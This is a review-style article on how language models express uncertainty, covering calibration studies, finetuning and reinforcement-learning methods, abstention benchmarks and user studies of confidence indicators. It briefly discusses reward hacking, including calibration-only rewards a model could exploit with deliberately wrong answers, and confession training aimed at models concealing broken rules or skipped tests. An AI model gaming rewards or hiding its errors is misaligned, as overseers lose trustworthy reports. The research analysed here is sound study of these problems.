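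The paper tests a version of DPO that stops rewarding further certainty beyond a limit, which is lower where the original model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, the model trained this way made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for ordinary DPO, but its calibration error was still 0.33. After a single pass, the difference in confident errors was only 2%, so the limit mainly prevents the harm from training too long.

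Post-training also weakens methods that measure disagreement among repeated answers. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51, about chance, on the chat models. When sampled ten more times for each confident error, the chat models repeated 68% of the errors unchanged.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to train a model to report uncertainty is to finetune it on examples that pair questions it can't answer with "I don't know". But the right label for a question depends on what the model knows. Suppose a training example gives Mark Bils's correct birth date. The example teaches a model that has stored the date to state something it knows, but it teaches a model without that knowledge to produce dates it has no basis for. Labelling the question "I don't know" instead would teach the first model to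 withhold a fact.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, take the labels from the model itself. Their method, CoKE, works like this:

1. The model answers a large set of trivia questions. No answer key is needed.
2. The confidence score is the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. Questions below a low threshold count as unknown and those above a high one as known. The method leaves out those in between.
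3. Finetuning teaches the model to admit ignorance on the unknown questions and keep its answers to the known ones.
4. Each question appears in three forms: whether the model knows the answer, the question itself, and whether it is sure of the answer it gave. A penalty on differences between the three pushes the model to be consistent.

The tests used questions the original model had got right, to see how many right answers survived, and questions it had got wrong, to see how often the new model declined or found the right answer. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with PopQA covering many obscure subjects:

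| Method | Trivia: right answers kept / errors avoided | PopQA: right answers kept / errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| "I don't know" labels from an answer key | 81% / 78% | 63% / 84% |
| CoKE | 76% / 74% | 71% / 83% |

The answer key worked better on trivia, which both methods trained on. CoKE did better on PopQA, which neither had seen, although its advantage was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model originally got about 22 of every 100 PopQA questions right. After CoKE, it kept about 15 of those right answers and still gave wrong answers to about 13 of the other 78 questions. On obscure subjects, most readers would probably accept losing nearly a third of the right answers to avoid most of the wrong ones, but that is still a large loss.

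CoKE's labels also have the flaws of token probability. If a model assigns high probability to a false date, CoKE labels the question as known and trains the model to keep giving that date. *The Alignment Paradox* suggests that such confident errors are common in chat models, the kind CoKE starts from.

Labels can also go out of date, because finetuning may teach the model some of the missing facts or make it worse at recalling others. Chen and colleagues try to limit this by adjusting only the attention layers, on the theory that facts sit mostly in other layers. This protects the labels' accuracy while the model is trained on them, but not afterwards. If a developer later trains the model on newer text, the model may keep declining questions it can now answer.

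Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem. The model produces new answers throughout training and an automatic grader scores them, so the feedback reflects the model's current abilities.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model also states a confidence, that number has no effect on its reward, so training gives it no reason to be accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

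$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and its expected reward is then $p^2$. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For a model that is right about Bils's birth year 60% of the time:

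| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The average reward is still higher for answers that are more likely to be right, because $p^2$ grows with $p$. If the model states 80% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.64, compared with 0.36 for the 60% answer.

The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average, while an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, the highest possible score. A model could then maximise its reward by answering every question in the second way. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could be exploited like this.

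Not every proper scoring rule works here. Suppose the reward were 1 point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. An honest 60% answer would then earn

$$0.6 + 0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

An obviously wrong answer such as "banana", given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score better by giving it than by giving a real answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Squared error avoids this incentive because its penalty never exceeds the 1 point that a right answer earns.

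The derivation shows which behaviour gets the most reward, but not whether training will produce it. A model can state $p$ only if something in its activations or written reasoning carries information about $p$. Otherwise, the best it can do is state its average accuracy on questions that look similar.

### Results inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

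| Training | Similar questions: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 54% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 54% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

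The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets it did better than every alternative in the table, but its calibration error of 0.21 is still large, so a user couldn't trust a stated "80%" on an unfamiliar subject. Discrimination transferred better, with almost the same AUROC on both kinds of question, though 0.68 is only moderate.

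The gain comes mainly from the training, not from having the model write about its doubts. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its error on similar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for honest confidence had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tasks. Another version first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. On the other tasks, its calibration error was only 0.18, but its accuracy was 44%, compared with 51% for the version trained without those examples.

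These results support the method for subjects where a developer can grade many answers. Obscure subjects have few reference answers, so the training would have to transfer from better-documented subjects, and the method is weakest when it depends on such transfer.

### Rewarding a match with the model's own disagreement

A model's answers to repeated questions provide a training signal that needs no answer key. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use it to train for faithful uncertainty, the match between stated and intrinsic confidence. Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. The training goes like this:

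1. The model writes several replies to each question, with a confidence score after every sentence.
2. For each sentence $i$, the researchers compare the stated score $c_i$ with an intrinsic confidence $g_i$, which they estimate from agreement among samples. The share of sentences where the two are close is the reply's actual faithfulness, $F_{\text{actual}}$.
3. The model then predicts how faithful its own scores were. Call this prediction $F_{\text{predicted}}$.
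4. The accuracy of that self-judgment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

5. Training strengthens replies that earn more than the average for their question. If a reply is more faithful than average, the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness is multiplied by $1 + Z$.

Suppose the scores match in four of five sentences, so actual faithfulness is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.9, $Z$ is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.99. If it predicts 0.2, the multiplier falls to 1.64. An accurate prediction therefore increases the reward for a faithful reply, but it can't make up for low faithfulness. The full reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration, so this part of the training uses an answer key.

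Afterwards, a separate language model turns the scores into hedges. It receives the reply, suitable phrases for each sentence's score, and details such as the intended audience. Because this step is separate, a developer can change the style without repeating the training. Human raters preferred these hedges to those from an earlier finetuning method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context.

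The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets, including mathematics and difficult science. The table shows average faithfulness, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt telling the model it is good at judging itself | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Finetuning on hedged examples | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-judgment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
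| Reinforcement learning with it | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Same, with numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the full method, both models scored above 0.80 on every test set, so the skill transferred well to new subjects. Training on mathematics problems or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. Accuracy did not fall. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, but they had only the special prompt, so this comparison mostly shows that training for a measure works better than prompting for it.

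The self-judgment mattered most for Qwen. Without it, the model scored 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection. With the self-judgment, Llama reported its own consistency more faithfully, but that consistency became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The Brier score of its intrinsic confidence worsened from 0.20 to 0.26.

This approach is limited because a faithful model states its repeated errors without hedging, as in the conspiracy-theory example. In *The Alignment Paradox*, chat models repeated about two-thirds of their confident errors, so faithful wording would leave many of the worst errors without a warning. The approach is more useful for questions where the model's answers vary.

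### Whether reasoning training helps

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about models trained to reason step by step. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average.

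The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers deleted necessary information from problems, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Across training checkpoints of another model, Tülu 3, finetuning on examples and on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it.

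Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models stated their confidence better than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the non-reasoning version (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.21 against 0.25) and its AUROC was higher (0.72 against 0.64). The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the paper's tables list identical results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in reasoning mode.

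Yoon and colleagues stopped models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer, to track how their confidence changed. On a question about ancient Athens, one model kept the right answer, Cleisthenes, throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Calibration generally improved as reasoning went on, and it got worse when the parts where a model explored alternatives were removed.

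The findings are compatible because the studies tested different behaviors. Yoon and colleagues used answerable questions and told the model to give a confidence level. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly used faulty or incomplete questions and checked whether the model would object. They found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning than in the final replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway. Reasoning can therefore reveal doubts, while a reward for final answers teaches the model to leave them out of the reply.

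Later evidence makes the benefit of reasoning look less dependable. Reasoning models were much better calibrated in the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, but Ren and colleagues found that reasoning often made models worse at recognising gaps in their knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained a model to reason using an ordinary reward, and its confidence scores were no better than chance at picking out its right answers. The review of metacognition by Liu and colleagues cites work in which reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did. It also cites a study in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made self-assessment worse, though that study only covered tasks that manipulate digits.

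Reasoning training doesn't have to make models abstain less. The models in *AbstentionBench* are old by now, and Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong answers shows that a current reasoning model can often decline to answer. The behavior that training rewards seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

### Training models to confess

If rewarding good answers teaches models to hide their doubts, a developer could reward honesty separately. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and didn't let it affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

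Joglekar and colleagues then tested the model in situations unlike its training, including some that measured hallucination. The model often confessed honestly when its answer was flawed, and training improved this modestly.

A model can honestly confess to an error only if it has some sign that its answer is wrong. If it skipped a required test or broke a rule, it can often find the evidence by comparing what it did, as recorded in its own text, with what the user asked for. A false birthday leaves no such evidence, and if the model's activations represent the date as a known fact, the model will honestly report that the answer is correct. Rewarding confessions removes a reason to conceal errors, but it doesn't by itself give the model the information it needs to notice this kind of error.

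### Hedging style without knowledge behind it

All these methods can teach a model to hedge based on how a question looks rather than whether it knows the answer. Models often give wrong answers to questions that involve obscure names or ask for exact numbers, so a model can earn much of the reward by hedging on all of them. Its hedges would sound sensible, and it would do well on questions like those it trained on. But it would also hedge on obscure facts it had stored and confidently give wrong answers to questions that looked familiar.

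Prompting can have a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* found that telling a Llama 3 model to express uncertainty removed only 6% of its confident errors, while the share of right answers it still gave fell to 65%. Confident errors are the hardest to catch, but the prompt suppressed right answers far more often, so it did not make the model more discerning. When Qwen was trained without the self-judgment, its score fell from 0.75 on PopQA to 0.20 elsewhere, so it also seems to have learned a habit suited to one set of questions.

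One useful check needs no answer key. When only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives shouldn't add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_k \bar{q}_k \le 1$$

Here $\bar{q}_k$ is the average confidence the model reports when it gives answer $k$. A model that answers 1958 with 70% confidence on some attempts and 1961 with 60% on others fails, because the total is 1.3. Damani and colleagues' models, trained to report honest confidence, had totals close to 1 on the training task but often above 1 on other subjects. Passing alone proves little, since a model that reports 10% confidence in every answer will usually pass.

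A stronger test changes the model's knowledge while keeping the question the same, as in the finetuning experiment proposed earlier for "I don't know". After the model learns a few facts about an obscure person, its stated confidence should rise only for those facts.

Researchers can also test whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model by checking whether a second model predicts its errors just as well. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had a modest advantage in predicting their own errors, but the newer training methods need the same check.

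The easiest test for a developer is to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on questions that look alike, such as those asking for the birth years of several hundred equally obscure economists. The wording of the questions and the fame of the economists barely help predict which answers are right, so a model that bases its confidence on those cues will have an AUROC near 0.5. A higher AUROC would mean that its confidence depends on which of these facts it has stored.

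## Telling people where and why a system is unsure

A confidence score is useful only if it reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence an ordinary answer conveys. Its 122 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The participants never saw the models' confidence scores, which came from token probabilities.

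| Answers | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Readers who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the models' answers on it. The models are old, and the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so readers saw more doubtful answers than most users would.

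Another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations came in three lengths, from a single sentence of about 9 words to as many as 115. Readers rightly adjusted their estimates to the stated confidence. But they also found longer explanations more convincing, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

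A chatty style can have a similar effect. In a Penn State study, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose hedges match its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer or "sure" on a high-confidence one. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used such a system for long, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on its hedges or stop noticing them.

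Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. In the exam experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A warning is much more useful if it also gives the reader a way to find the right answer.

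### Why a warning on every answer tells readers nothing

Many chat services show a permanent line saying that AI can make mistakes. It may be news to a first-time user, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. A warning changes the odds that an answer is right by this factor:

$$\frac{\text{share of right answers that carry the warning}}{\text{share of wrong answers that carry the warning}}$$

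If every answer carries the warning, both shares are 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and puts a warning on 14 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. An answer with a warning has a 36% chance of being right, and one without has a 92% chance. A reader who checks only the 22 answers with warnings will find 14 of the 20 errors. If every answer has a disclaimer, a reader who checks 22 at random will find four or five errors on average.

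The same reasoning applies to a model that hedges constantly, because "I may be wrong, but" in front of every sentence is a disclaimer that the model writes itself.

### What different warnings let a reader do

The examples below are all warnings a system might give about Mark Bils's birthday, with invented figures.

| Form | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "60% confident" | Compare it with the confidence they need |
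| Hedge | "He was probably born in 1958" | Get a rough sense of the doubt while reading |
| Mark on one detail | "Born in 1958, on March 22 (unsure)" | Check the day and use the year |
| Stated reason | "My answers agree on the year but not on the day" | Decide whether to search, rephrase the question or give up |
| Standing notice | "This system gets 60% of economists' birth years right" | Decide whether to ask at all |

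A single confidence score or hedge for a whole reply works badly when most of the reply is right. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study didn't measure memory, and the paper contains no such figure. Illingworth noticed only because he knew the paper, and he points out that an exact figure makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. Marking "27%" as uncertain would have pointed other readers to the problem.

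Marking uncertain passages has drawbacks as well as benefits. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which highlighting passages by how factual they were made answers easier to check. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A system that marks too much will have the same problem as a universal disclaimer.

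A standing notice can be informative, even though it looks like a disclaimer, because it differs between subjects, languages or periods. It can't show which answers within a subject are wrong, but it can tell people how to interpret an answer that carries no warning. This matters for a model like Llama 3.1, which hedged on about half the facts it didn't know in Arabic and hardly any in English.

### How people read a confidence score

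Warren and colleagues studied warnings in three stages in 2025. They interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

In one interview study, people wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would rule out most of these readings, but the developer would have to measure that figure first.

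In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People were more likely to search online or look at the sources the chatbot gave.

For the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants saw one of these:

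- no indicator
- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated an answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Those who saw a high-confidence indicator gave an average rating of 3.77, and those who saw a low-confidence one gave 3.62. The difference is about 4% of the scale's length, which is small given that one version of the low-confidence indicator put the chance of being right at 30%. These participants also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so they could barely tell them apart.

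Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the least trust and plain labels the most. The difference was small, and neither format differed significantly from showing no indicator.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the indicators stopped making a difference. This is to be expected, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need an estimate of whether it is wrong, but Warren and colleagues treat it as a sign that indicators have limited effect. The small effect before participants were told is more worrying.

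Even that result doesn't show that good warnings fail, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. Participants also saw only one answer each, so they couldn't learn whether to believe the indicator. The experiment measures how far an unfamiliar warning sways people. To find out how much people can learn from warnings, researchers would need a longer study in which the warnings track errors.

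Participants' trust rose by 0.45 on the five-point scale when they learned that an answer was right, but fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. On average, trust also fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57) than after a low one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should lean towards showing low confidence. That might protect the product's reputation, but lowering every score would make the scores less useful to readers. Improving calibration would protect the reputation and keep the scores useful.

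### Whether readers will check

Few people check an answer by opening its sources. According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would skip the sources when in a hurry, and some had followed links to pages that didn't exist.

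A source can make an answer look reliable even if nobody opens it. In the experiment, participants trusted answers with source icons more than answers with percentages, although they saw a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. The icons appeared on both right and wrong answers.

The people interviewed preferred a short quotation from the source next to the claim it supports, because it takes less effort to check and shows exactly which part of the answer the source covers. A reader who sees a date marked "unsure" could also compare it at once with the sentence in the source, if the system has found one.

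McVerry reports that verification tools made users of the Penn State chatbot more sceptical. Scepticism helps people reject wrong answers, but someone who becomes equally sceptical of every answer is no better at finding errors. A fair test of such a tool would also count how many right answers people rejected.

### Telling a faulty question from missing knowledge

An ambiguous question needs rephrasing, and a missing fact needs a search. If a system gives the wrong reason for its uncertainty, people will rephrase a question that was already clear or search for something nobody knows.

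In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, their April 2026 study, Ren and colleagues had models either answer a question or label it as faulty or beyond their ability. The answerable knowledge questions required combining several facts, and the unanswerable ones had no objective answer. Let $h$ be the share of the answerable questions it failed that it labelled as beyond its ability, and let $f$ be the share of faulty questions it gave the same label. Its score for recognising its own gaps then works out to:

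$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2h}{1 + h + f}$$

A model that reports half of its knowledge gaps and mislabels 10% of the faulty questions as gaps in its own knowledge scores 62.5. The score for spotting faulty questions is calculated the same way, with the labels swapped. A program that answered nothing and chose between the two labels at random with equal probability would score 50 on both.

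On knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 78 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 for spotting faulty questions, and both scored 67 for recognising gaps in their own knowledge. Eight of the 18 models averaged below 50, the score a coin flip would get.

A low score can mean that a model attributed its uncertainty to the question or that it gave a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues read the errors and found that models often gave the wrong reason for abstaining. One question asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it often described the question as vague. Another asked how much chocolate two people made in a day, without giving either person's rate. Models often introduced symbols for the missing values and then cited their own inability to work them out.

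The scores also don't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered, because every question it declines counts as one it failed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 got only 10% and 8% of the answerable knowledge questions right, compared with 32% for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored much worse on recognising its gaps. The figures don't show how much of that difference comes from declining too often.

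Asking for a reason seems, by itself, to have little effect on how often a model abstains. On one set of questions, two models abstained about as often when they had to choose between labels for the reason as when they could just say "I don't know".

Ren and colleagues also trained models to give better reasons for being unsure. They took mathematics problems, made some far too hard and removed necessary information from others. The model earned 1 point for answering correctly or for correctly identifying a problem as too hard or incomplete, 0 for saying that an ordinary problem was beyond it, and −1 for anything else. After training on 5,000 problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B raised its score for recognising its gaps in mathematics from 19 to 61. On knowledge questions, which it hadn't trained on, its score rose from 36 to 54. Its accuracy hardly changed.

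That transfer is encouraging, but the model may partly have learned that it can't answer questions that look hard, and questions that combine several obscure facts also look hard.

### Answers that change from day to day

Some reasons for doubt involve time and place. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency, and fairness on civic questions.

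Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports that many chatbot answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent.

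Someone who asks once can't see that the system would answer differently tomorrow. The system could detect some of this variation by generating several answers before it replies. But those answers would all leave out a rule change made since training, and the same Scottish exception. For these questions, a date and a place are more useful warnings than a percentage. From "This was the rule in England in March 2025", a reader in Glasgow, or one asking a year later, knows what to check.

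Answers also change because the web changes. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing articles that debunked them, and again afterwards. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model said a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real, but all three corrected their answers after the fact check appeared. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

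OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which don't match what ordinary users see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair objections to using the trial to rank products. Full Fact also chose the claims because they were false and circulating, so the 39 errors don't give a general error rate. Still, several corrections depended on someone having published a fact check. During breaking news, a chatbot that has found no reliable report about a picture should say so and give the time of its search.

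### What developers ask for and what they publish

Anthropic's rule is that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The experiments with readers show why Anthropic can't check this by examining the model alone: readers take some of their confidence in an explanation from its length and tone. A developer would have to show answers to people and compare how confident they are in those answers with how confident the model is.

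Developers also publish little that would support a standing notice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model releases, so readers can't tell from those reports in which subjects to trust a model's confidence. Accuracy by subject would be a start, but it doesn't show how often wrong answers come with a warning. In a useful entry, a developer might report (with figures invented here) that in October 2026 the model answered 320 questions in English about economists' birth years, got 60% right, and hedged on a third of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Readers could use real figures of this kind to decide whether to ask the model such a question and how far to trust an answer without a hedge.

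### One question answered three ways

Suppose someone asks what *Rhyme and reason*, the paper that Illingworth wrote with Kirsten Jack, found. A system that made the same errors as Claude's summary might reply:

> The 2019 paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

With a general disclaimer, the reply would be:

> The 2019 paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. AI can make mistakes, so check important information.

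The disclaimer is true, but it would also appear under a correct answer, so a reader can't learn from it that both numbers are wrong or where to look.

A better system might answer the question several times, keep what stayed the same, and search for a page where the reader could check the rest:

> Two community groups wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems. The paper came out in **2019 (unsure)**. When I tried to recall the details, I got different years and findings, so I've left the findings out. The paper's page at the journal *Climate Risk Management* gives the date and a summary.

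The year is still wrong, because the paper came out in 2018. But a reader who needs the date knows that it is doubtful and where to find the right one, and nobody is left believing the 27% figure.
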